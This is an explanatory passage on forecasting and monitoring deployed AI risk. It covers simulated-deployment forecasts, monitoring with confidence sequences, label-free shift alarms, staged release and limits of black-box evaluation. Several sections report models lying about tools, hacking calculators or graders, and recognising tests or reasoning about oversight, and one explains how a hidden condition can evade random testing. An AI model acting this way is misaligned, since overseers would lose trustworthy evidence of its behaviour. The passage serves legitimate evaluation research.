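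Across all three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of that correlation reflects the fact that lying about tools is always far more common than, say, extremist content, so the typical size of the errors is a more useful measure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of 1.5-fold and says that the largest errors can be roughly ten times larger. If the clinic's evaluator had taken the limit of 1.5 from this record, the error would have exceeded it about half the time.

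### Where the errors came from

After the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues could also replay GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This run had the right cases, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from how the replies were produced. It splits the total error into two factors:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / replay of GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay of GPT-5.4's conversations / forecast).

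The paper calls the first factor environment error and the second prefix error. They are the multiplicative versions of wrong responses and wrong cases, and like those, they can partly cancel each other out.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so the environment contributed at least a factor of 8. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since dealt with this difference. If they are right about the cause, it was an engineering fault, which is easier to correct than an error caused by a change in what users ask.

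Prefix error was smaller but may be harder to remove. A single model's misbehaviour rates varied from week to week, and for the typical behaviour this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Some of the weekly variation may be due to changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions after release. Williams and colleagues had sampled conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

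### Simulating an agent's tools

A chat reply usually depends little on external systems, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and many of the results depend on files and services that have changed since the task was first run. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be more realistic than simulating them, but the model could then cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

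Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model play the part of the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The tool simulator had four aids:

- the original conversation, including what the tools had returned
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
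- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, a language model judge compared one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and chose which was real. With a perfect simulator, it would choose the simulated one 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% when the simulator had all four.

A score near 50% shows only that this judge couldn't tell simulated from real, and the researchers had tuned the simulator against it over several rounds. A more direct check compared GPT-5.4's misbehaviour in simulations of its own tasks with its real record. The rates were similar, though OpenAI describes them as only just within the error bars.

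### Public conversations as a substitute

Only the developer has recent conversations to replay, so the researchers tested what outsiders could do with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers had received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations published. Replaying 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models gave an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would do better on a given behaviour were right 63.9% of the time.

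Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. With the old WildChat data, GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although no model in the original conversations had behaved that way.

The simulator's errors were about 37 times as large on six behaviours linked to agents and tools as on the rest. This is what one would expect if the simulator was run on unrepresentative cases. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

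Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which the grader uses to judge some kinds of deception. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error on these behaviours only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but it made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll then ranked models from several companies by their behaviour on WildChat. For 11 models, the order almost matched a ranking from Petri, an auditing tool from the AI company Anthropic that uses invented conversations. Sheahan and Carroll note that the two rankings could agree simply because both reflect general model quality. Agreement between two simulators doesn't validate either one against deployment, and no outsider has the other companies' real deployment rates to check the rankings against.

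### Rare failures and new abilities

Williams and colleagues warn that their method can't be expected to find rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has less than a 10% chance of including such a failure. OpenAI puts the practical limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, it still relies on adversarial tests, in which people or other models try to make the model fail.

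One remedy would be to replay more of the conversations likely to cause trouble, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. This is importance weighting, which requires overlap, so it can make rare kinds of conversation easier to study but can't help with kinds that nobody has had yet.

New abilities cause that problem. If a model can suddenly control a user's computer or work for days on its own, people will ask it for things they never asked its predecessor. Williams and colleagues say that their results on the GPT-5 series are not evidence that the method would still work after such a sudden jump in abilities. The method passed one smaller test of novelty. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the simulated replies would have found it before release. But this is a single, fairly common behaviour, and they call it limited evidence.

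Replayed conversations have one more advantage, which is that models recognise them as tests much less often than handwritten prompts.

### Simulators for cars and robots

In a physical system, the next situation depends on what the machine has just done. A simulated car that brakes slightly late is in a different situation a second later, so small errors can build up in a way they can't in single chat replies. Developers still have a strong reason to simulate, because showing by road tests alone that an automated car is about as safe as a human driver would take hundreds of millions of kilometres.

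*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulated and real driving tests. According to the review, a simulator that is easier than the road gives false confidence because failures don't show up. One that is harder than the road, or simply wrong, gives false alarms, so engineers spend time on faults that the real car doesn't have. Some of the studies it cites found that failures in simulation only partly carried over to physical vehicles, and that different simulators gave different results for the same driving system.

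They also divide a test into six parts, each of which can be real or simulated: the road and weather, other road users, the sensors, the estimate of the car's position, the steering and brakes, and the computer running the software. A real car can drive among simulated pedestrians, and a real onboard computer can process simulated camera images. Using more real parts doesn't by itself make the result more reliable, since the part that matters may still be simulated.

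Of the 235 studies, 94% report some measurement or validation, but only 61 report more than one of the following: how well the sensor data match, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and whether the outcome is safe. A simulator can produce convincing camera images even if nobody has checked that the simulated car brakes at the same moment as it would on the road. The safety outcome is the measurement that matters for deployment risk, and matching images are at best indirect evidence of it.

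Robotics researchers are now replacing hand-built simulators with world models, networks that generate video of what a robot's cameras would show after each action. *RoboWorld* (2026) presents one of the most accurate so far and reports 4,186 simulated attempts by general-purpose robot controllers, starting from the same scenes as a set of real trials. The simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.989.

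A high correlation means the simulator ranks the controllers well, but the fidelity gap can still be large. If three controllers succeed 20%, 30% and 40% of the time in simulation and 60%, 70% and 80% in reality, the correlation is perfect and every forecast is 40 points too low. Such errors occur in both directions. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) found that world models tended to underestimate how often real robots succeed, until further training on real trials raised the correlation to 0.87. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), the simulated tasks were easier than the real ones. That comparison covered only three controllers, with five real attempts at each task, so its correlation is a weak test.

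Using a world model also requires a way to judge whether an attempt succeeded, often another AI model. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that errors in the video and errors in the judging both affect the forecast, and that such simulators need to be checked against paired real outcomes. It cites a study that used more than 1,600 real trials for this.

### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

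If real trials are available, an evaluator can use them to correct the simulator as well as to check it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a large number of simulations and repeat a small random share of them in reality. In its simplest form, their estimate is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs.

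The second term estimates the simulator's bias and removes it. The result is right on average, however inaccurate the simulator is, as long as the pairs and the extra simulations both come from the deployment distribution.

Suppose the evaluator at the second clinic obtains diagnoses for a random sample of patients and runs the same patients through the simulator. If label shift holds, the error rate for these patients averages 12.5% in simulation and 14% in reality, so the correction is 1.5 points. Adding it to a simulation with the right marker rate gives the correct 14%. Adding it to the original simulation, where only 40% of patients are marker-positive, raises the estimate from 11% to 12.5%, which is still 1.5 points too low. The error remains because the paired results correct the simulator's wrong responses, not the wrong mix of patients in the extra simulations.

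For their robot experiments, Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and took most of their extra simulated objects from a separate online collection. They removed objects with no real counterpart, but the guarantee still assumes that the two sets are alike.

They tested a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and now had to do the same with other objects. With 60 real objects alone, the 90% confidence interval for its average score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.187 wide. When they added up to 700 simulations, the interval narrowed to 0.16. They estimated that this saved over 25% of the real trials needed to get an equally narrow interval without simulation.

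The gain depends on how well simulated results predict real ones, case by case. The correlation was 0.72 for that robot and 0.59 for a second, more general controller, where the saving was just over 20%. Without the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about zero and simulation brought no benefit. Adding more simulations also stopped helping beyond a certain point. Even with 50,000, the interval stayed wider than a limit set by the differences within the 60 pairs.

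Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give a formula for this limit. They multiply the simulated results by a weight chosen to suit the correlation ρ. With n pairs and k extra simulations, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · (1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)) · (variance of a single real result).

As k grows, the middle factor approaches 1 − ρ². Simulation can therefore remove at most 81% of the variance when the correlation is 0.9, and at most 25% when it is 0.5, no matter how many simulations someone runs. If the correlation is low, some of the paired data can be used to train a model that predicts the real result from the simulated one and features of the scene. This can raise ρ, but it leaves fewer pairs for the estimate.

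A useless simulator does no harm at its ideal weight, which is zero. In practice, though, the weight has to be estimated from the same few pairs. Badithela and colleagues found that intervals from this kind of method can contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level, and that adding simulations can make this worse. Their own intervals are valid at any sample size, so they are safer for a release decision.

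Neither method solves the problem of rare accidents. A failure that happens once in a million trials will almost certainly not appear in sixty pairs, so the pairs can't be used to correct for it. Luo and colleagues say that estimating an average is only one part of validation and that rare, severe cases need separate tests.

### From past releases to the next one

A simulator's good record on earlier models supports its forecast for the next model only if the fidelity gap stays similar between models. The published figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 allow a rough test. For GPT-5.2, the simulated rate of harassment was 37.6 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 56.0, a ratio of 1.49. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by that ratio gives 54.4, much closer to the real 63.4. Doing the same for all nine kinds of disallowed content improves four forecasts, worsens two and barely changes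 three. So part of the gap seems to persist between models, which fits Williams and colleagues' suspicion that their simulator has some fixed bias. But for help with non-violent wrongdoing, the correction turns a nearly perfect forecast into one off by a factor of 1.4.

The study's 60 pairs of forecast and outcome also provide less evidence than 60 independent pairs would, because they come from only three releases, and all the forecasts for one release share the same software and conversations. If the next release is exchangeable with those three, it has a 1 in 4 chance of producing the worst errors yet, but a model with new abilities would not be exchangeable with them.

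OpenAI has kept using the method. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, calls the chat simulation "still experimental" and says the estimates are sometimes significantly biased. The simulation also leaves out safeguards that operate outside the model, so OpenAI expects real rates to be lower than the forecasts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the coding version to a later model, using 54,218 internal tasks. The earlier score didn't carry over, as the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 42.6% of the time, down from 49.5% in the earlier study. The judge was also a newer model, so the simulator may have become less realistic or the judge may have become better at spotting simulations.

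The card relies mainly on comparing GPT-6 Astra, which received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which received 73 on the same tasks. The difference is far too large to be chance. Comparing two models in the same simulator is sensible because any bias that multiplies both rates equally cancels out in the ratio. The ratio is still wrong if the simulator distorts one model's behaviour more than the other's, and GPT-6 Astra mentioned the possibility of a test more often in its reasoning. OpenAI presents the result as a signal about internal use, not as a direct measure of safety for the public.

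Using a simulator during development can also make its past accuracy a less relevant guide to how well it will predict deployment. OpenAI says it has already used findings from the simulation to guide changes to its models and expects to do so more. If a team keeps adjusting a model until its simulated rate falls, some of the changes may work only in the simulator, just as repeated use of a test set inflates a score. The gap between the simulated and deployed rates would then grow even if the simulator stayed the same.

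A robotics team can guard against this by running paired trials on each new controller before selling it. A chatbot developer can measure the gap for the current model at any time by replaying its own traffic, but can't measure it for the new model until real users are talking to it.

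## Measuring risk from outcomes after release

Once the second clinic is using the model and learns its patients' diagnoses, it has labelled samples from Q. Suppose it picks 400 patients at random, waits for their diagnoses and finds that the model was wrong about 52 of them. The estimated error rate is 13%, with a 95% interval of about 9.7% to 16.3%. The calculation is the same as for a held-out test set and requires no assumption about how P and Q are related. Unlimited outcomes of this kind would identify R_Q for the period sampled.

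The interval contains both 12.5% and 14%, so it doesn't show whether covariate shift or label shift was the better assumption. Narrowing it to 0.75 percentage points on either side would take about 7,700 diagnoses. Counting false alarms and missed cases separately is more informative. Among 400 patients, covariate shift predicts about 40 false alarms and 10 missed cases, while label shift predicts about 8 false alarms and 48 missed cases. If the 52 errors are 10 false alarms and 42 missed cases, label shift is much closer to the truth.

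The 13% still depends on some assumptions:

- The clinic sampled its patients at random. Suppose label shift holds and patients whose disease the model missed are twice as likely as others to return and have a diagnosis recorded. The records would then show an error rate of about 23% instead of 14%.
- The labels are correct and arrive in time. If 5% of the diagnoses are themselves wrong, at random, a true error rate of 13% will look like 16.7%.
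- Future patients will resemble the ones already monitored. This can fail even when the model stays the same, as the weekly variation in Williams and colleagues' chat models showed.

The clinic can do something about the first two by choosing patients at random and having a second doctor check some of the diagnoses, but no amount of past data can guarantee the third.

### Looking at the results more than once

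Most clinics would check a model's results repeatedly instead of waiting for 400 diagnoses and checking once. An ordinary confidence interval is valid for one check at a sample size chosen in advance, and each extra check is another chance for random variation to produce a wrong interval. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) simulated a lower confidence limit that should be wrong at most 10% of the time. The limit met that standard when it was computed once, but when it was recomputed as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at some point quickly rose above 10%.

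They use a confidence sequence instead. This is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at once with the stated probability. Their monitor works as follows:

1. Choose the tolerated risk, either as a fixed number or as R_P plus a margin.
2. If it depends on R_P, compute an upper confidence limit for R_P from held-out data and add the margin to that.
3. After each new outcome or batch of outcomes, update the lower limit of the confidence sequence for R_Q.
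4. Raise an alarm when the lower limit passes the tolerated risk.

A false alarm can happen only if at least one of the two limits is wrong. If the upper limit fails with probability δ₁ and the confidence sequence with probability δ₂, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂, however long the monitoring lasts. The guarantee requires independent outcomes and a loss with a known maximum, but it holds under any kind of shift, including slow drift.

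The simplest way to build a confidence sequence is to divide the permitted chance of error among the looks. If look number i gets a share of 6/(π²i²), the shares add up to 1 over an endless series of looks. Suppose the clinic tolerates an error rate of 10%, allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and looks after every 100 diagnoses. At the fourth look, 13% of the 400 diagnoses have been wrong. This look gets about 3.8% of the 5%, or a 0.19% chance of a false alarm, which puts the lower limit at about 8.1%. That is below 10%, so there is no alarm. A single planned look at the same 400 patients would have given a lower limit of 10.2% and raised an alarm. If the error rate stayed at 13%, the alarm would come at the 18th look, after 1,800 diagnoses.

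Podkopaev and Ramdas get tighter limits by using confidence sequences that account for the overlap between looks at the data and for how little the losses vary. Even so, the absence of an alarm means only that there isn't yet enough evidence to raise one.

In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then monitored it on distorted ones. Moving the digit to a different position in the image, arguably the mildest distortion to a person, was the only one that consistently raised the error by more than the permitted 10 points.

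When Q drifts, the monitor tracks the average risk over all cases so far, which can hide a recent change. If the clinic's error rate is 8% for the first 1,000 patients and then jumps to 20%, the overall average doesn't reach 10% until another 200 patients have been seen. One remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any of them does. This loses the lifetime guarantee, and a false alarm will probably come eventually, but if each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average wait for one is at least 1/δ cases. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another detector of this type and shows that the expected detection delay is shorter for larger rises in risk.

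### Correcting an automatic grader

Human labels are expensive, so many teams have a language model grade most of the cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to use such grades without trusting them. With N cases that only the grader has scored and n that a person has scored as well, the estimate is

λ · (average grader score over the N cases) + average over the n cases of (human score − λ · grader score).

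The second part removes the grader's bias. Badithela and colleagues corrected their robot simulator's bias in the same way, with λ set to 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased, and that with a suitable λ its variance is no higher than that of an estimate from the human labels alone.

Suppose a language model reads the clinic's later medical notes and flags the predictions it judges to be wrong. Among the 400 patients with diagnoses, 52 predictions (13%) were wrong. The model flags 40 (10%), of which 31 were wrong and 9 were correct. Among 10,000 other patients, it flags 11%. With λ = 1, the estimated error rate is 11% + (13% − 10%) = 14%, and the interval extends about 2.7 points on either side, compared with 3.3 using the diagnoses alone. Getting the same precision from diagnoses alone would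 take about 580 patients. With the best λ here, about 0.7, it would take about 660. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends making this comparison, in "effective human labels", to decide whether a grader is useful enough to include.

As with the simulator, the correction is valid only if both sets of cases come from the deployment distribution, so diagnoses from the first clinic cannot be used.

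The correction also works poorly for rare failures. Suppose a chatbot fails once in 1,000 replies, and the grader catches half of the failures and never flags a good reply. A random sample of 400 replies will contain a missed failure only about one time in five. Otherwise, the correction is zero, and the estimate is about half the true rate, with an interval that is far too narrow. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* suggests adding two invented cases to the labelled set, one false positive and one false negative. With 400 labels, this widens the interval to at least 0.7 percentage points on either side, seven times the failure rate. Such a wide interval is fair because 400 labels provide little information about a failure this rare. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds that a corrected grader has the biggest advantage over human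 labels when the rate is near 50%.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the corrected estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor. The guarantee against false alarms still holds as long as λ at each step depends only on earlier data. In the paper's tests, each step supplied one human label and 15 unlabelled cases. On a question-answering task, the risk passed the limit at step 280. With human labels alone, the monitor raised its alarm at about step 530. With a weak grader added, the alarm came at step 509, and with GPT-4.1 as the grader, it came at step 450. Even the best grader therefore removed only about a third of the delay. The default settings also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is more than most clinics would accept.

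### A change in inputs and a rise in risk

Inputs are free and available immediately, so it's common to monitor them instead of outcomes. But a change in the inputs may do no harm. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) gives an example with a model trained to predict income in California. The average inputs in Washington, DC and in South Dakota differ from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate is 17.1% in California, 14.9% in DC and 27.8% in South Dakota.

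At the second clinic, an input monitor would soon notice the jump in the marker rate, even if the marker were never wrong there.

The cause of an input change also matters, because the same shift can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the system that prepares the data. For example, more positive markers could mean sicker patients or a badly set machine. The method in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the observed changes of both kinds on old cases with known labels, then estimates the model's current performance and how much repairing the fault would help. Separating the two causes generally improved both estimates on real datasets with simulated faults. Because the labels come from old cases, the estimates can't account for changes in the outcome that the inputs don't reveal.

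### Alarms that need no new labels

Several recent methods try to detect harmful shifts from inputs and predictions alone. No such method can work for every shift, so each relies on an assumption about where the model makes its mistakes.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the first one's errors. They use labelled data from P to find a cutoff for the predicted error above which most cases have high actual errors, then track the share of new cases above it. Their guarantee against false alarms assumes that the share of cases flagged despite a low error doesn't rise after release. On artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, the method caught 83% of the harmful shifts that the same monitor would have caught with true labels, and 11% of its alarms were false. On census data from different US states and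 years, under 2% of its alarms were false, but it caught only 48% of the harmful shifts.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extend this to models that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled inputs. They use the model's own uncertainty in place of a second model. For 0-1 loss, their lower limit on the risk is essentially

share of new cases flagged as uncertain − share of old cases flagged although the prediction was right.

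This is valid if correct predictions don't get flagged much more often than before. More precisely, any increase in the share of flagged correct predictions must not exceed the share of new errors that go unflagged. The assumption held in nearly all of the image tests. The monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps under severe noise, raised none where the risk remained tolerable, and detected a model that had collapsed into giving every image the same label.

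The clinic's model shows how the assumption can fail. The model is less certain about marker-positive patients, so the monitor flags them. At the first clinic, 16% of all patients were flagged despite a correct prediction. Subtracting this from the 50% flagged at the second clinic gives a lower bound of 34% on the error rate there, but the true rate is 12.5% under covariate shift and 14% under label shift. If the marker rate had stayed at 20% and the outcomes had reversed, the lower bound would be 4% and the true error rate 92%. The clinic is a hard case because its model has only two levels of confidence and doesn't adapt. Schirmer and colleagues also found that the assumption failed for an unadapted model under severe noise. In Zhang and colleagues' image test, which used a fixed model, this type of monitor never raised an alarm even though the risk had passed the limit. Checking the assumption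 requires labels from Q.

A third approach looks for disagreement, as Rosenfeld and Garg's critic does. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, draw many slightly different versions of a model's last layer and record the largest share of predictions on which any one version disagrees with the original. They raise an alarm when this share exceeds 90% of the values seen on held-out data from P, so about 10% of unshifted batches cause a false alarm. The table gives the share of harmful shifts they detected.

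| Inputs in the batch | Heart disease, new hospitals | New photographs | Tissue slides, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The heart-disease results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for batches of 50. The method rarely raised an alarm on hospital records from later years, where the model's performance had hardly fallen.

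Nguyen and colleagues also offer a proof that disagreement of this kind implies a rise in error. They assume that the correct labels follow the same rule in both settings, that the total variation distance is at most κ, and that the disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is a small error allowance. But disagreement between two fixed models can't rise by more than the total variation distance, so the last condition can't be met unless κ and ε are both zero. The support for the method therefore comes from their experiments, not the proof.

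At best, all of these alarms indicate that the risk has probably risen. Measuring how much it has risen requires labels, as *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes about sequential detectors.

### Using inputs to decide when to buy labels

A sensible compromise is to let a change in the inputs trigger more labelling and let only the labels trigger an alarm. Cao works out what this can save. Suppose a monitor may have a false alarm within m cases with probability at most m/A, the tolerated risk is τ and the risk has risen to r. Even with every case labelled, the worst-case average delay is at least roughly

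log A / h, where h = r · log(r/τ) + (1 − r) · log((1 − r)/(1 − τ)).

With A = 100,000 and a tolerated error rate of 10%, detecting a rise to 20% takes about 260 patients, and detecting a rise to 13% takes about 2,500. (This is a stricter standard for early false alarms than the one behind the earlier figure of 1,800.)

If the clinic can label only a share b of its patients, and chooses them without looking at their inputs, it must also wait for the next label to detect a change. If it labels every 100th patient, a change just after one label goes unseen for the next 99 patients. Cao proves that, in the settings the theorem covers, no schedule based on past labels avoids an extra delay of about 1/b cases. A trigger based on inputs can avoid this delay if the harmful change also changes the inputs.

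In tests on two census tasks, even the best of three label-only schedules took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as the input trigger to detect harmful natural shifts. The trigger did badly when the errors changed but the inputs didn't. With labels for 0.2% of cases, it missed the change in all 500 runs of one task, while a combined rule missed it in 49 and a label-only rule in 2. The trigger also led to heavy labelling when shifts were harmless. In DC, where the model had become more accurate, it requested over 99% of the labels. The second clinic would need a similar amount of labelling, but with its marker rate up by 30 points, a short period of heavy labelling would be worthwhile.

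### Staged release

Every label in these examples comes from a patient already exposed to the model. Staged release limits how many people are exposed while the error rate is still uncertain. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) describes an automated version for software experiments. The team sets a budget for total harm and a small acceptable probability of exceeding it. Before each stage, the algorithm uses the outcomes so far to estimate how much of the budget remains. It then exposes as many users as it can while keeping the stage's harm within that amount with high probability. It stops when it estimates that the budget is used up.

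The clinic could follow the same principle with a budget of 100 errors. A first stage of 100 patients can't exceed it, whatever Q is. If the model is wrong about 13 of them, the budget has 87 errors left, and a 95% upper limit for the error rate is about 20%. At that rate, a second stage of 350 patients would have about a 1% chance of exceeding the budget. After both stages, the clinic would have 450 labelled patients. If it had used the model on 10,000 patients before checking, an error rate of 13% would have meant 1,300 mistakes.

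Outcomes from the first stage of a release indicate later risk only if the early patients resemble the later ones. A pilot with volunteers or on one ward measures the risk only for that group. Selecting randomly from all eligible patients avoids this problem, but the first stage will probably still miss a type of patient who makes up 1 in 1,000.

A diagnostic model can also run in the background, with its predictions hidden from the doctors. Comparing those predictions with later diagnoses gives its error rate without exposing anyone to its mistakes. A chatbot can't be tested as easily, because what the user does next depends on its reply.

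If a stage goes badly and the team retrains the model, the old outcomes don't measure the new model. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained each configuration many times to locate smartphones in mines. One configuration easily passed a test based on its average result, but the 5% quantile of its results was less than a tenth of the chance level. They therefore base release decisions on the 5% quantile, which makes sense when only one of the trained models will be used.

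### Late and missing outcomes

Some outcomes take months to arrive. If a diagnosis takes three months and the clinic sees 100 patients a week, the clinic will have used the model on about 1,300 patients before the first result comes back. Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor accepts late batches of labels without losing its guarantee, but it can't raise an alarm about patients whose outcomes haven't arrived.

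Early outcomes can also be misleading. Suppose label shift holds at the second clinic, so that 2% of patients are false alarms and 12% are missed cases. A follow-up test reveals the false alarms within a week, but after three months only half of the missed cases have been found, and the records still list the others as healthy. The measured error rate is then 2% + 6% = 8%, the same as at the first clinic, although the true rate is 14%. Counting only patients whose follow-up is complete removes this bias but requires a longer wait.

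Other outcomes are never recorded because the model's prediction determines who gets tested. If the second clinic orders follow-up tests only for marker-positive patients, under label shift it will measure an error rate of 4% and find none of the cases the model missed. Ulichney and Coston's selective-labels estimator can't correct for this, because it requires every kind of patient to have some chance of a recorded outcome. The clinic could create that chance by testing a random 1 in 20 of its marker-negative patients, then count each result 20 times.

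### Harms too rare or too severe to wait for

For rare harms, monitoring takes so long to detect an increase that most of the damage is done before an alarm. Suppose a serious injury happens in 1 of every 100,000 uses and the rate then doubles. By Cao's formula, with A set at 100 million, detecting the change would take about 4.8 million uses with known outcomes, during which about 95 people would be injured.

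Risk is also harder to measure from outcomes when some failures could be severe. The guarantees for confidence sequences require a maximum loss, and the limits widen as that maximum rises. If one failure could be thousands of times as bad as an ordinary mistake, we can learn very little about the average loss from a long record of ordinary mistakes. And if a single failure would be unacceptable, the first informative outcome is the failure that the release decision was supposed to prevent.

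## When the system reacts to deployment or changes it

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that the model is a fixed rule and that releasing it does not change Q. The clinic's marker rule is fixed, because it receives only a marker result and gives the same answer in a test as on a ward. A language model receives much more, including signs that somebody is testing it, and its behaviour may depend on them. Q can change even with the marker rule, because doctors who act on its predictions can change who falls ill.

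### A condition that is rare in tests and common in use

A model that reacts to signs of a test is still a function of its input if the input includes those signs. But test inputs may overlap poorly with deployment inputs, because most inputs in real use lack the signs and a test suite may contain almost no such inputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) works out how much error this can cause in an estimate of deployment risk.

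The set-up has a hidden condition that each input either meets or doesn't. Inputs meet it with probability at most e in evaluation and at least d in deployment. A safe model and an unsafe one give the same outputs whenever the condition is absent. When it is present, the unsafe model's expected loss differs by L, so the two deployment risks are at least dL apart. An evaluator runs one of the models on m random test cases and estimates its deployment risk. For at least one of the two models, the expected error of that estimate is at least

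(dL/4) · (1 − e)^m.

This is the earlier two-world argument with a finite sample. The factor (1 − e)^m is the lowest possible chance that no test case meets the condition.

With e = 0.0001, d = 0.5, L = 1 and m = 1,000, the numbers from the earlier example of a region that training data rarely reach, the expected error is at least about 0.11, or 11 percentage points. The factor of 1/4 is smaller than necessary. If no test case meets the condition, the errors for the two models add up to at least dL whatever the evaluator answers, which raises the bound to about 0.23. If the safe model's risk is 0% and the unsafe model's is 50%, always answering "25%" without running any tests would be off by 0.25, only slightly more than this bound.

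An evaluator would need 10,000 random cases on average to find one that meets the condition, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. Even then, seeing the failure doesn't show how often the condition occurs in deployment. This problem doesn't arise in the theorem, which involves only two models with known risks.

The bound is a worst-case result, and Srivastava says it doesn't imply that ordinary trained models contain such a condition. The condition also doesn't have to involve tests. In one of the paper's examples, engineers test a self-driving car almost entirely without snow, and a customer then drives it in a snowy region. The bound doesn't cover engineers who think of snow and test in it, because it applies only to evaluators who draw random cases from the test distribution and have no inputs from Q. If half of all deployment inputs meet the condition, a random sample of ten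 deployment inputs will include at least one that meets it with 99.9% probability.

Srivastava also considers evaluators who choose each test case based on earlier results, and proves a bound of (eL/4)(1 − me), or about 0.002 percentage points with the same numbers. The bound is so small because the proof scatters the condition over the inputs at random. The average deployment input then has only a probability e of meeting it, and so does every query, however the evaluator chooses it. The result shows that choosing queries adaptively may not raise the chance of finding a well-hidden condition above the product me. It does not show that an adaptive evaluator must miss a failure that affects half of deployment. Srivastava needs a separate theorem to show that, and the theorem assumes that deployment inputs depend on a cryptographic secret the evaluator doesn't have.

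The paper suggests solving this with a probe that looks inside the model and detects the condition, and it gives a sample size that doesn't depend on e. That sample size can't be right when e is tiny, because the method estimates losses from test cases, and only cases that meet the condition provide information about the loss there. With e = 0.0001, about six of 60,000 test cases would meet it.

### How often a model recognises a test

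Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, in GPT-5.2. They compared real ChatGPT conversations, replayed ones and several traditional tests, using three measures:

- Detection: a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 reads the whole record and judges whether it came from a test.
- Stated awareness: a monitor looks for private reasoning in which the model says that someone is testing its alignment.
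- Metagaming: a monitor looks for reasoning about the oversight process.

| | Detection | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.8% to 29.1% |

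Scheming means covertly pursuing unintended goals, and reward hacking means satisfying a grader without doing the task properly.

The detector relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its false alarms on real traffic came largely from users testing the model's abilities or seeking help with school assignments. Detection measures what a copy of the model can work out when asked, not what the model considers while doing the task. But the monitors also flagged awareness and metagaming as affecting the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in replayed conversations.

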